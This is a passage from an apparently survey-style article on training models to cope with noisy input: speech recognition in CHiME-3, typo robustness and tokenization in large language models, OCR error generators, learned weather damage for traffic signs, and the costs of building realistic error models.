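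YOND is consistent with Bayes' rule because it still uses P(x̃ | x). It estimates the noising process when it receives the photograph, and the transformation turns unfamiliar noise into the kind it trained on. This works for cameras because two numbers describe most of the noise, and a single photograph contains thousands of pixels from which to estimate them. But stripes and other fixed patterns don't fit the two-number formula, and the comparison leaves out the darkest pictures, where such faults are strongest.

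### Recognising and cleaning speech in the same recordings

The photographs test only systems that remove noise. The CHiME-3 speech collection allows a comparison of removing and ignoring noise on the same data. It contains recordings of people on buses, in cafés, in pedestrian areas and on streets reading sentences aloud to a tablet with six microphones, as well as simulated recordings made by adding recorded background noise to clean speech. *An analysis of environment, microphone and data simulation mismatches* (Vincent, Watanabe and colleagues, 2017) compares how well results on the simulated recordings carry over to real ones. The simulation is fairly realistic but leaves out echoes and the differences between the microphones.

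The mismatch barely affected speech recognisers. When one team in the CHiME-3 challenge trained a recogniser on simulated speech alone, its word error rate on real recordings rose by only 3 to 4 percent in relative terms. Vincent and colleagues attribute most of this increase to the smaller training set. A recogniser has to recover the words, so it can ignore less of its input than a topic classifier can, but it doesn't have to reconstruct the sound.

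Results varied far more for beamformers, which combine signals from several microphones to suppress noise. These are word error rates in percent after each kind of beamforming, so lower is better.

| Beamformer | Real recordings | Simulated recordings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.7 | 18.7 |
| MVDR | 18.2 | 10.8 |
| Delay-and-sum | 12.4 | 14.5 |
| Guided by a network trained on simulated speech | 10.4 | 10.2 |

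MVDR minimises noise while leaving sound from the speaker's direction unchanged. It works very well on the simulated recordings, where speech reaches each microphone along a straight line. On a real tablet, reflections change the apparent direction at each frequency, so MVDR cancels part of the speech along with the noise. Delay-and-sum only aligns the microphone signals and averages them. It is less precise, so a small error in the assumed direction does little harm.

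MVDR involves no training, so its failure shows that a wrong assumption about sound can do harm, but doesn't show whether wrong training noise can. The network-guided beamformer is a better test, and its results go against the hypothesis. It was trained only on simulated speech, yet it nearly halved the error rate on real recordings. On the separate test speakers, a version with more varied training data and a final rescaling cut errors by 56 percent on real recordings and 55 percent on simulated ones.

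A likely reason is that the network only has to classify whether speech or noise dominates at each moment and frequency, which is a fairly easy task. The beamformer then estimates how the speech reaches each microphone from the recording itself. Like YOND, the system learns a general ability from synthetic data and estimates the specific conditions when it is used.

Another speech-cleaning network, which estimates the full spectra of speech and noise, did depend on real data. Training on real recordings alone gave a word error rate of 22.2 percent on real test speech, and adding a much larger simulated set raised it to 26.3 percent. But the two sets also had different targets. The simulated recordings came with perfectly clean speech, while the researchers had to estimate the clean speech for the real ones, and their estimates still contained some noise. When Vincent and colleagues estimated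 the targets for both sets in the same way, the error rate with simulated data fell to 23.9 percent, so about 60 percent of the apparent harm came from the targets rather than the noise.

They also left one environment out of the training data and tested on it, keeping the amount of training data constant. Averaged over the four environments, this raised the recogniser's error rate from 19.5 to 21.3 percent, a relative increase of 9 percent. Leaving the environment out of the speech cleaner's training raised the error rate by a relative 6 percent if the recogniser trained on that cleaner's output, and 14 percent if it did not. These results show no consistent extra sensitivity in the system that removes noise, though the systems tested are about a decade old and the sizes of the effects may differ in current ones.

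Nearly all of the speech cleaner's loss came from bus noise, which changes slowly and lies mostly below 400 hertz. Pedestrian-area noise changes quickly and spreads over many frequencies. Leaving out the café or the street made almost no difference, probably because the remaining environments contained similar sounds. For this speech cleaner, covering the different kinds of noise mattered more than matching the noise exactly.

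## Do large language models still need noise training, and with which noise?

Typos still make large language models less accurate, and training on noisy text can reduce the damage. But in the fine-tuning experiments of *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, the benefit was clear only when random noise damaged most of the words. At the error rates of ordinary writing, there is little lost accuracy for noise training to recover.

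The main reason is pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection. Most of that text comes from the web and includes people's typos. The words that follow "teh" are usually the ones that would have followed "the", so the model learns to treat the two spellings alike. This works much like data augmentation, except that the errors are real and occur about as often as people make them. Namysl and colleagues got a similar benefit on a small scale by retraining word vectors on misread text.

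Pre-training covers common errors much better than rare ones. If models get their robustness from pre-training, realistic typos should do less harm than random ones, and noise training should help most with errors that are rare on the web.

### How one wrong letter changes the tokens

Most language models read text as tokens, which are whole words or fragments from a fixed vocabulary, rather than as individual letters. A tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, and the model turns each one into a vector. A common method, byte-pair encoding, builds the vocabulary by repeatedly merging the most frequent pair of neighbouring symbols in a sample of text. The tokenizer then applies the same merges to new text.

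Suppose a tokenizer has learned only three merges, first "o" and "r" into "or", then "or" and "k" into "ork", and finally "Y" and "ork" into "York". The last column counts the tokens one must insert, delete or replace to turn the original token into the new ones.

| Input | Tokens | Token edits |
|---|---|---|
| York | York | 0 |
| Yorkk | York, k | 1 |
| Vork | V, ork | 2 |
| Yprk | Y, p, r, k | 4 |
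| Word missing | none | 1 |

One wrong letter can therefore change the token sequence more than removing the whole word would. Frequent typos may be an exception. Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2026), in *TokSuite*, explain that a tokenizer trained on web pages with many examples of "teh" is more likely to give it its own token than one trained on carefully edited text. The model can then learn a single vector for the typo.

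To isolate the effect of the tokenizer, Altıntaş and colleagues trained 14 language models with the same architecture, starting values and mix of training text but different tokenizers. Two unusual tokenizers made their models substantially more robust than the standard ones did. One of them, ByT5, splits text into single bytes and has a vocabulary of 259 tokens. Because every model was trained on the same number of tokens, the ByT5 model was trained on less text, about 100 gigabytes compared with 471 for the model with the Gemma 2 tokenizer.

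A developer who chooses such a tokenizer before pre-training may need less noise training later. But reading small units isn't enough, since Belinkov and Bisk's character-based translation models also failed on human misspellings.

### Missing words and wrong characters

*When Is Noise Response Universal?* compared randomly removing whole words with randomly replacing characters. It tested nine embedding models and 18 large language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. For the embedding models, it measured how much of their clean-text score on a sentence-similarity task they kept when the text was noisy. For the language models, it measured how closely next-token probabilities for noisy text matched those for clean text.

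The table shows how much the models differed from one another, as the standard deviation across models divided by their mean.

| Models | Words removed | Characters replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding models | 2.2% | 14.2% |
| Large language models | 2.0% | 4.8% |

Every embedding model kept 87 to 89 percent of its score on clean text when 10 percent of the words were removed, but 51 to 63 percent when 10 percent of the characters were replaced. A developer can therefore predict the effect of missing words from tests on other models, but should test each model separately for character errors.

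The paper attributes the difference to tokenization, and several of its experiments support this. Among embedding models that share a tokenizer, the spread under character noise fell from 14.2 percent to between 5.6 and 8.6 percent. After the same training, a model that reads single characters kept 70 percent of its clean score at 10 percent noise, while three models with ordinary tokenizers kept 49 to 55 percent.

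The two noise levels are not equal, though. Replacing 10 percent of the characters damages about 41 percent of five-letter words, whereas deleting 10 percent of the words affects only that 10 percent. At this level, character noise caused 6 to 10 times as many token edits as word deletion. Much of the difference comes from the larger number of errors, since a single wrong character caused 2.7 to 3.7 token edits and a single missing word caused 1.0 to 1.7.

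The arrangement of the errors also matters. When wrong characters came in runs of twelve instead of singly, at the same total error rate, token edits per token fell from 0.73 to 0.36 and the spread between embedding models fell from 14.3 to 5.6 percent. OCR errors also cluster, so tests with scattered random errors may exaggerate the harm OCR errors do to a model that reads tokens. The document classifiers in the papyrus experiment showed the same pattern.

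### Simulated typing errors in twelve languages

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a typo generator called MulTypo for *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*. It replaces a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard, inserts an extra letter, leaves one out, or swaps two letters that a typist would hit with different hands. Insertions are about half as likely as each of the other errors. The generator puts more typos in longer words, almost always leaves the first letter of a word unchanged, and never alters numbers.

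MulTypo uses hand-written rules that borrow a few facts from studies of typing, so it lies between random and measured noise. People judged its typos more natural than random ones in all of the twelve languages except Arabic. In English, they accepted an average of 10 of 15 sentences with MulTypo's typos, compared with 4.8 with random typos.

Zhao and colleagues tested 18 open models from the Gemma, Qwen and OLMo families, with up to 13 billion parameters. At one typo per ten words, the smallest Gemma model with instruction tuning (further training to follow requests) lost 9.9 percent of its average score, and the largest lost 3.7 percent. Larger OLMo models also tended to lose less, but the smallest and largest Qwen models both lost 5.7 percent. Instruction tuning raised scores on clean text without making the models more robust.

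The effect of typos varied more between tasks than between models. At this rate, typos barely reduced performance at deciding whether one sentence follows from another, but they reduced performance at solving maths problems step by step much more. Qwen's accuracy on the maths problems fell from about 40 percent without typos to about 27 percent at seven typos per ten words.

The language mattered as well. These are the relative changes in score at one typo per ten words, averaged over tasks.

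| Language | Gemma | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | +2.0% | −5.6% | −3.0% |
| German | −1.5% | −4.0% | −6.4% |
| Russian | −11.9% | −4.7% | −15.8% |
| Bengali | −10.6% | −17.5% | −5.9% |

The models handle typos well in English and German, which fits the idea that robustness comes from pre-training, because the web contains so much text in both languages. But Russian is also common on the web, and two of the three model families handle its typos badly. OLMo's small loss in Bengali is weak evidence of robustness, since it scored only 20 there on clean text.

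Ordinary English contains fewer typos than this test. If the loss is proportional to the number of typos, a typo rate of 2 percent, close to the estimate for Reddit posts, would lower Qwen's score by about 1 percent of its value. In English, noise training could easily reduce accuracy on clean text by as much.

Adding examples to the prompt did not help either. Zhao and colleagues gave the models up to five worked examples whose questions contained typos and whose answers were correct, which is the closest a prompt can come to noise training. Typos lowered performance by almost the same amount however many examples the models were given.

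### Are realistic typos less harmful than random ones?

Zhao and colleagues also compared MulTypo with random typos and with real edits from Wikipedia's history, testing one 4-billion-parameter Gemma model in four languages. Higher scores are better.

| Task | Random, 10% | Real edits, 10% | MulTypo, 10% | Random, 40% | Real edits, 40% | MulTypo, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence inference | 56.3 | 57.7 | 55.8 | 48.8 | 50.2 | 49.3 |
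| Reading comprehension | 74.8 | 73.1 | 76.6 | 63.2 | 63.6 | 64.9 |
| Exam questions | 35.7 | 37.8 | 43.4 | 33.2 | 33.9 | 37.5 |
| Maths problems | 46.9 | 53.3 | 53.8 | 26.0 | 36.2 | 42.7 |
| Translation | 35.5 | 35.2 | 35.4 | 30.2 | 28.1 | 31.4 |

They conclude that models cope better with realistic typos than with random ones, perhaps because similar typos occur in the pre-training text. Their results support this for MulTypo but not clearly for the real Wikipedia edits. The real edits did more harm than random typos in 7 of 15 comparisons, including those from a third test at 70 percent. MulTypo did less harm than both in 12 of the 15, so it may be gentler than real input. However, some of the Wikipedia edits are not typos, because they replace a word with one of a different meaning.

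MulTypo may also be milder because its rules spare first letters and numbers. A reader can often guess a word from its first letter, and a maths problem stays solvable as long as its numbers are intact. Zhao and colleagues do not say whether their random typos also spared numbers. If those typos did change numbers, that could explain much of the gap in maths, which widened to 38.8 against 12.0 at the 70 percent rate.

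### Misspelled words and changed numbers

The role of numbers is clearer in a study of LLaDA, a diffusion language model, which starts with hidden positions and fills them in over several steps instead of writing from left to right. In *Unsure but Certain*, Yadav, Patro and Agneeswaran (2027) tested LLaDA on GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems. It solved 37 percent of the problems when they swapped neighbouring characters at a noise level of 15 percent, and 76.5 percent when they used misspellings from Wikipedia's list of common ones, which changed 15.9 percent of the words.

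The misspelling list contains no numerals, so every number stayed intact, but swapping characters can change numbers. In the invented problem "Tom buys 12 pens at 15 cents each", if the noise turns 12 into 21, the correct total becomes 315 cents. The answer is still scored against 180, so a model that read its input correctly would be marked wrong. In the swapped version of GSM8K, only 46 percent of the problems kept all their numbers.

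LLaDA's accuracy on clean problems was 56 percent in the main experiment, 20 points lower than its accuracy on problems with misspellings. Misspellings can't plausibly make maths that much easier, so the two experiments probably differed in some other setting. The results therefore don't show that the swaps were twice as harmful as the misspellings.

Changed numbers may not explain the whole gap either. Yadav and colleagues used another language model to pick out the swapped problems whose numbers and question were still the same, and LLaDA solved only 33 percent of them. This check is imperfect because it agreed only weakly with a direct comparison of the numerals. But the result suggests that swapped characters also make the words harder to understand, which would be expected if the common misspellings were already familiar from pre-training.

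A developer who tests a maths system with random character swaps could conclude that it needs noise training even if real typos would hardly affect it. Training on such swaps can also teach the model false solutions, because a swap may change a number in the problem while the answer stays the same. Leaving numbers unchanged avoids this and doesn't require measuring real errors.

### Fine-tuning on random noise

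*When Is Noise Response Universal?* tested noise during instruction tuning on two Qwen models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. The researchers replaced random characters in some of the training inputs and, for comparison, trained the same models on clean inputs. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from training with noise.

| Model and task | Clean test | 5% noise | 10% noise | 20% noise | 30% noise |
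|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, news topics | +1 | −3 | +2 | +5 | +13 |
| 1.5B, sentiment | −3 | −2 | −2 | −3 | +5 |
| 7B, news topics | −4 | −5 | −3 | −5 | +5 |
| 7B, sentiment | 0 | +1 | +5 | +6 | +19 |
| Average | −1.5 | −2.3 | +0.5 | +0.8 | +10.5 |

The paper emphasises a gain of 19 points and describes clean accuracy as preserved, but two of the four clean scores fell by 3 or 4 points. The average gain is close to zero until the noise affects 30 percent of characters, a level that damages about 83 percent of five-letter words. Even the lightest noise in the table damages about 23 percent of such words, roughly ten times the rate of misspelling in Reddit posts. The paper gives no margins of error, so the smaller differences may be due to chance, but nothing in these results suggests that random noise helps with ordinary typing.

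Another experiment in the paper shows that the benefit depends on how robust the model already is. The researchers fine-tuned the last layers of several language models on noisy text and measured how often the most probable next token stayed the same at 10 percent character noise. Models that started above 60 percent did not improve, while those that started below 50 percent gained 7 to 16 points. The training updates also had to be small. When they were ten times as large, the models forgot so much that their accuracy on the actual task fell to almost zero.

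The evidence on which random noise to use is mixed. An embedding model kept 52 percent of its clean score when tested with 10 percent character noise. Training on character noise raised this to 59 percent but did not help with missing words. Training on a mixture of character, word and keyboard noise protected against character errors just as well and kept the model robust to missing words.

The kind of noise used in training hardly mattered for large language models. Their outputs were as stable under character noise after training on missing words as after training on character noise, though the two averages cover different numbers of models (six and nine). The paper gives no result for the same further training on clean text, so some of the improvement may not come from the noise.

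Yadav and colleagues tried a form of stability training on LLaDA, using swapped characters as the noise. On 100 problems, accuracy under noise rose from 37 to 49 percent, which they describe as recovering most of the loss. On 400 problems, it rose only from 37.2 to 40.5 percent, recovering about 18 percent of the loss.

The training also copied the model's overconfidence. LLaDA's average confidence had fallen only from 0.988 to 0.982 under noise, even though it made many more mistakes. Its internal activations distinguished clean from noisy problems almost perfectly, so they contained the information needed to lower its confidence.

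All these fine-tuning experiments use synthetic noise for both training and testing, so they can't show whether random noise prepares a language model for real users. A direct test would fine-tune one copy of a model on clean text, one on text with random noise and one on text with measured noise, then compare them on messages that people typed. All three copies would get the same amount of data, and the two noisy sets would have the same share of damaged words.

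### Real transcripts in training

*Beyond Clean Text* comes closer to real use because it trains and tests on actual speech recogniser output. The task is to find words in Bangla news that announce an event, such as an arrest or a flood, and name the event's type. The researchers trained each model either on about 4,500 news sentences or on those sentences plus 3,700 labelled transcripts. They tested on clean news, on other transcripts, and on news with simulated Bangla typing errors.

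BanglaBERT and XLM-R are encoders, which read a whole sentence and label each token. Gemma and Llama are generative models, which write out their answer. They also received definitions of the event types. Each cell gives the F1 scores without and then with transcripts in the training data.

| Model | Clean news | Real transcripts | Simulated typos |
|---|---|---|---|
| BanglaBERT Large | 68.9 → 68.8 | 58.3 → 69.4 | 50.3 → 52.4 |
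| XLM-R Large | 70.6 → 71.2 | 56.9 → 69.3 | 61.4 → 62.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 60.6 → 65.6 | 59.5 → 65.4 | 53.7 → 59.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.6 → 65.0 | 55.2 → 66.4 | 54.6 → 61.6 |

Training the encoders on one real source of errors did little to prepare them for another. Training on transcripts raised their scores on other transcripts by 11 to 12 points but on typos by only 1 to 2. Similarly, training on the output of a single OCR engine failed to prepare the embedding models for old newspapers.

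Mixed training helped Llama as much as it helped the encoders on transcripts, and far more on typos. The paper concludes that encoders benefit more, because the gap between their clean and noisy scores narrowed more. Averaged over the two noisy tests, BanglaBERT's gap shrank from 14.6 to 7.9 points and Llama's from 2.7 to 1.0. But Llama's gap shrank less only because its clean score rose too.

The generative models also improved on clean text, so they probably benefited mainly from having nearly twice as many labelled examples. Adding 3,700 clean sentences instead of transcripts would show how much of the improvement came from the errors. The encoders' scores on clean text barely changed with the extra data, so their gains on transcripts more likely come from training on transcripts, though these differ from written news in vocabulary and style as well as in their errors.

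The model that loses fewer points to noise isn't necessarily the best choice for noisy text. When trained only on clean news, XLM-R lost 9 points to typos and Llama lost 3, yet XLM-R still scored 7 points higher on the damaged text. With 40 percent of the words corrupted, the larger generative models were better at recognising an event word that was itself misspelled, but they mostly lost that advantage when the errors affected only the surrounding words.

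## What does a realistic error model cost, and when does it pay?

When errors lower a model's score by only a point or two, as ordinary English typos often do, no noise model can improve the score much. When the loss is larger, a developer has to decide whether measuring the real errors is worth the extra effort over using random noise. Training is usually cheap. Bourne estimates that fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter corrector costs between 10 cents and a few dollars, and Ochilov and colleagues trained their Uzbek corrector in 12 hours on one graphics card. Most of the expense comes from obtaining realistic errors and checking that they resemble the input the system will receive.

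### Ways to obtain measured noise

| Source of errors | What it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-corrected pairs | Real noisy input and people to correct it | Labour |
| Edit histories | A site that keeps old versions of its pages | Some edits change the meaning instead of fixing an error |
| Rendered text | Clean text, fonts and the OCR engine | Artificial pages |
| Synthesised speech | Clean text, a speech synthesiser and the recogniser | Voices unlike those of real speakers |
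| Sensor calibration | The sensor and test shots of a simple target | Noise sources missing from the formula |
| Unpaired examples | One set of clean inputs and one of damaged inputs | The learned model may change more than the damage |
| A prompted language model | Clean text and a fee for each token | Errors that may differ from those of real writers |

In *Robust Learning for Text Classification with Multi-source Noise Simulation*, Xu, Ding and colleagues (2021) wanted to detect figures of speech in Chinese pupils' essays after commercial OCR engines had read the handwriting. To make the test data by hand, they hired over 20 people to copy out about 6,200 sentences and photograph them. They say that producing enough training data this way would be extremely expensive. They also collected about 40,000 pairs of human and OCR transcripts to train a noise generator. These pairs need no task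 labels, so the same generator can be used for other tasks.

The generator helped little more than random edits. Averaged over three tasks and two engines, a classifier built on the language model BERT had an F1 of 76.8 when trained on clean text, 78.5 with random edits and 79.0 with the generator. The half-point difference could easily be due to chance, since each test set has only 48 to 156 positive examples.

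Changing the training method helped more. Training on a mixture of three kinds of simulated noise gave 79.4. Xu and colleagues then kept this mixture but added a stability loss and concentrated on the noisy copies that the model represented least like their originals, which gave 81.5. They did not try this method with random edits, which a developer could test cheaply before paying for 40,000 pairs.

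Some teams can reuse existing corrections. *PreP-OCR* (2025) takes its error probabilities from a small set of corrected text published for a 2017 competition. *ICDAR 2026 HIPE-OCRepair Competition on LLM-Assisted OCR Post-Correction for Historical Documents* (2026) includes manually verified transcriptions that could also be used this way. But Ochilov and colleagues cite evidence that OCR errors depend heavily on the collection, so a confusion matrix from one archive may fit another poorly.

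Real pairs of noisy and corrected text can be worth the labour when training a corrector. *Leveraging Text Repetitions and Denoising Autoencoders in OCR Post-correction* (2019) started from OCR output with a word error rate of 29.1 percent. Training on hand-corrected text lowered the rate by 12.4 points. Training on realistic artificial noise lowered it by 5.7 to 5.9 points, which was less than half as much but clearly better than training on uniform noise.

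Bourne, by contrast, found that a corrector trained on computer-written articles, with noise probabilities estimated from real pairs, did better overall than those trained directly on the same pairs, though it also had more training text. But on the more heavily damaged half of the test articles, a corrector trained on real pairs did best. A small set of real pairs may therefore be more useful for estimating noise than as training examples, at least when the damage is light.

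*Investigation of Error Simulation Techniques for Learning Dialog Policies* (Fazel-Zarandi, Tiwari and colleagues, 2019) compared two ways of imitating a speech recogniser's errors, using an Amazon voice assistant that answers questions about films. One method turned text into synthetic speech, added background noise and ran the recogniser on the result. The other drew errors from a confusion matrix of words and short phrases, estimated from about 48,600 transcribed user requests.

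Deletions made up 33 percent of the real errors, 58 percent of those from synthetic speech and 31 percent of those from the matrix. Real errors come from accents and other causes as well as background noise, so matching the overall error rate with noise alone sometimes required so much of it that the recogniser returned nothing. Yet 16 people who tried assistants trained with each method gave both the same average rating, 3.09 out of 5.

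Fazel-Zarandi and colleagues prefer the matrix because it is simple and quick to run. But building it requires transcribed recordings, which synthetic speech does not, and a team without them would have to pay for them first. *Data Augmentation for Training Dialog Models Robust to Speech Recognition Errors* (2020) suggests using a general speech collection instead, ideally one with a similar vocabulary.

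Language models can also generate the errors. *To Err Is Human, but Llamas Can Learn It Too* (2024) compared grammar correctors trained on errors from a prompted GPT-3.5 with correctors trained on errors from fine-tuned Llama 2 models, using 100,000 sentences per language. After a final round of training on real corrections, the two performed very similarly. The generated errors added almost 2 points in German, about 0.4 in Estonian and nothing in Ukrainian, compared with training on the real corrections alone. A team that already has good real corrections may gain little from generating more errors.

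### How much of the rendering pipeline is necessary?

To build the 2021 generator, Namysl and colleagues rendered 10 million clean sentences (about 253 million words) in 90 fonts and ran Tesseract 4 on the images, so nobody had to correct any text. For the word-level version, they aligned each original sentence with its OCR output and split the two into word pairs, such as "nice" and "mice". The generator is small, with about 7.7 million parameters.

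Bourne considers rendering and recognising whole documents impractical for projects with few resources, partly because realistic page layouts are hard to generate automatically. Rendering single sentences avoids this problem but leaves out errors that layouts cause, such as text from two columns running together.

The appendix reports how accurately generators trained on different amounts of text predicted the OCR output for held-out pairs.

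| Sentence pairs | Generator by word | Generator by sentence |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 93.3% | 91.6% |
| 10,000 | 94.6% | 90.1% |
| 100,000 | 95.1% | 95.3% |
| 1 million | 95.4% | 94.9% |
| 10 million | 98.3% | 95.7% |

These figures may overstate the quality of the small generators, because most characters in OCR output are correct and a generator can predict them by copying. The 1,000-pair generators also had only 100 pairs for validation.

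Name recognition is the more useful test. In that task, 1,000 training pairs, a ten-thousandth of the full corpus, were enough for the learned generator to beat random noise on clean text and the three Tesseract 4 sets. It fell slightly behind random noise on Tesseract 3 and human misspellings. Training on more text can help a generator reproduce one engine's errors more accurately, but it doesn't make those errors more like the errors from another source.

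The result matters most to teams that correct text by hand. At 25 words per sentence and an assumed 1,000 words an hour, one person could correct 1,000 sentences in about 25 hours, while 10 million sentences would take about 250,000 hours. Teams that render their text save less time. If Tesseract takes a tenth of a second per sentence, 10 million sentences take 278 hours of processor time, which several machines can share.

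However, the 1,000 pairs came from the same kind of artificial page as the tests. A sample from a real archive would need to cover the archive's different printers and states of decay, so it might have to be larger.

### Learned snow and rain

A generator can also learn image damage from clean and damaged images that aren't matched in pairs. In *From Snow to Rain*, Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2026) compared this approach with hand-written alterations for recognising traffic signs. Their generator follows MUNIT, which learns to translate images from one style to another. It takes a clean image and a list of numbers that controls the snow or rain, and outputs a damaged version.

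They trained a small network on 19,610 clean images of 32 by 32 pixels, plus an altered copy of each. They chose the learned damage in three ways. The method that takes the least compute draws the damage at random. Another draws ten versions and keeps the one that gives the network the highest loss. The method that takes the most compute adjusts the damage in ten steps to make the loss as high as possible. For the hand-written alternative, they used AugMix, which blends several simple image alterations.

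The table gives percent accuracy at the strongest of five damage levels, averaged over five runs. The generator also produced its strongest level of damage during training.

| Altered copies in training | Extra work per image | Snow | Rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | under 70 | 57.9 |
| AugMix | Several simple alterations | about 55 | 29.7 |
| Learned damage, random | One generator run | 76.1 | 59.2 |
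| Learned damage, worst of ten | Ten generator runs | 76.2 | 59.5 |
| Learned damage, adjusted | Ten optimisation steps | 75.8 | 62.8 |

Learned snow clearly helped, and the version that took the least work did as well as the others. Learned rain at the strongest level barely improved accuracy unless the researchers also adjusted it to be difficult. Training on milder rain, at level 2, gave much better accuracy on the strongest rain, reaching 66.1 percent with random damage and 70.2 percent with adjusted damage. Switching to the milder level gained about 7 points with no extra work per image, while adjusting the damage took ten times the work and gained about 4.

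Learned damage also improved calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A model that is 90 percent confident on a group of images but right on only 60 percent has a calibration error of 30 points for that group. On the strongest rain, the average calibration error was over 30 points without altered copies, 54.6 with AugMix and 20 to 22 with learned damage. Better calibration can justify a generator even when accuracy barely rises, if a person or another system takes over whenever confidence is low.

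Martínez-Martínez and colleagues recommend random learned damage as the efficient compromise, reporting that it does not perform statistically significantly worse than the adjusted kind. That is true in three of their four comparisons, but accuracy in rain was 4 points lower, a significant difference.

The poor AugMix result is weak evidence against hand-written noise in general, because the researchers replaced AugMix's usual loss with an ordinary one and did not test simple pixel noise or hand-drawn streaks of rain. Their formulas count only the computation in each training batch and omit training the generator and collecting the damaged images it learns from. The snow and rain come in five graded levels with 3,334 test images each, which suggests that software added them to the pictures. A generator can probably imitate such effects more easily than real weather.

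### What if the error model is wrong?

Noise training can lower accuracy on clean input, so its value depends on how much of the input is noisy. Suppose training gains g points on noisy input and loses l points on clean input, and a share p of the input is noisy. Average accuracy rises if p · g is greater than (1 − p) · l, which means

p > l / (g + l)

In the part-of-speech experiment of Namysl and colleagues, the word-level generator lowered the score on clean text by 0.20 points and raised it on the hardest Tesseract 4 set by 6.68, so it is worth using if more than 3 percent of the input is like that set and the rest is clean. The generator scored 0.14 points lower than the confusion matrix on clean text and 1.53 points higher on the same Tesseract set, so it is the better choice of the two only if more than about 8 percent of the input is like that set. These thresholds are rough because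 the losses on clean text are so small.

A corrector can do more harm because it rewrites the text. Ochilov and colleagues trained their first corrector on general news, and it damaged so many correct words in technical reports that the character error rate rose from 5.78 to 12.19 percent. They later rejected any correction that changed more than three characters in a line.

Measured noise can also become less useful when the source of errors changes. In *Interventional Speech Noise Injection for ASR Generalizable Spoken Language Understanding*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2024) argue that noise learned from one speech recogniser prepares a model poorly for another, and that running several recognisers adds a lot of overhead. They combine random and measured noise by choosing words at random, including ones the known recogniser usually gets right, and using a learned model to replace them with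 similar-sounding words, such as "queue" for "cue". They report that this worked on an unfamiliar recogniser about as well as noise learned from that recogniser, and sometimes better.

An archive that keeps its page images together with the corrected text can reuse that text when it replaces its OCR engine. It can run the new engine on the same images and get new pairs without correcting anything again.

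### A stepwise procedure

1. Train on random noise together with the clean text, and try a few noise levels.
2. Collect a small sample of real input, correct it by hand and label it for the task. Score the model on both versions. A better noise model can rarely win back more than the difference between the two scores.
3. Sort the remaining mistakes by the kind of error that caused them. Write rules for any kind that the random noise never produces, then retrain and measure again.
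4. If the gap is still worth closing, collect a second sample of real pairs. Use it to estimate a confusion matrix, train a generator or adapt the model directly, as the denoisers in low light did with six pairs.
5. Test on a new sample whenever the engine or the kind of input changes.

Synthetic test text cannot replace the real sample. A corrector with hand-written rules, one of the systems Ochilov and colleagues tested, restored 99.3 percent of the swapped Cyrillic and Latin letters in synthetic text but only 7.2 percent in real scans.

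Sorting errors by hand can reveal kinds that nobody expected. When Ochilov and colleagues classified 359 cases of swapped letters, they found that 9 percent were whole words in the wrong alphabet. Swapping each letter independently seldom produces such words, so they added a rule that switches whole words. But they took these frequencies from their test set, which may have slightly inflated the final result. Their final system also used text from similar reports and the limit on changes, so we can't tell how much of its gain came from the measured frequencies.

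It also helps to decide in advance what counts as success. The owner of the Uzbek documents wanted at least 15 percent fewer errors and no more than 100 new ones in 5,204 lines. The corrector trained on the right kind of error, but without measured frequencies, barely met the first target and introduced 286 new errors, whereas the final system introduced 84.

A small sample can reveal a large gap but may not show which of two noise models is better. If a model labels 88 percent of 1,000 words correctly, the margin of error is about 2 points. Comparing two models on the same words is more precise. If exactly one of them is right on 5 percent of the words, the margin for their difference is about 1.4 points, as large as the generator's advantage over random noise on the hardest Tesseract 4 set. With 4,000 words, the margin falls to 0.7 points. Words from the same page tend to share errors,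 so the true margins are somewhat wider.

### A break-even example

Suppose an archive wants to find names in its scanned newspapers. All prices in this example are invented. A developer costs $500 a day and needs one day to add random noise, three more to replace it with a confusion matrix, or seven more to replace it with a learned generator. Each missed or wrong name costs the archive 5 cents, and each point of F1 prevents roughly one such mistake per 100 names. The number of names needed to recover the cost is

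names = extra cost / (reduction in mistakes per name · cost of one mistake)

With the gains that Namysl and colleagues measured on the hardest Tesseract 4 set, this gives:

| Change | Extra cost | Gain in F1 | Names needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise to random noise | $500 | 3.30 | 0.3 million |
| Random noise to confusion matrix | $1,500 | 0.61 | 4.9 million |
| Random noise to learned generator | $3,500 | 1.38 | 5.1 million |

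An archive with 3 million names should use random noise if each mistake costs 5 cents. If each mistake costs a dollar, for example because lawyers rely on the results, the generator pays for itself after about 250,000 names. If the archive changes its engine halfway through the collection and the generator's advantage disappears, the generator needs about 10 million names to pay for itself at 5 cents a mistake. The generator could also have no advantage from the start, since realistic noise did worse than random noise on the genuine Luxembourgish newspapers. The archive should therefore check the remaining gap on its own pages before it spends the $3,500.
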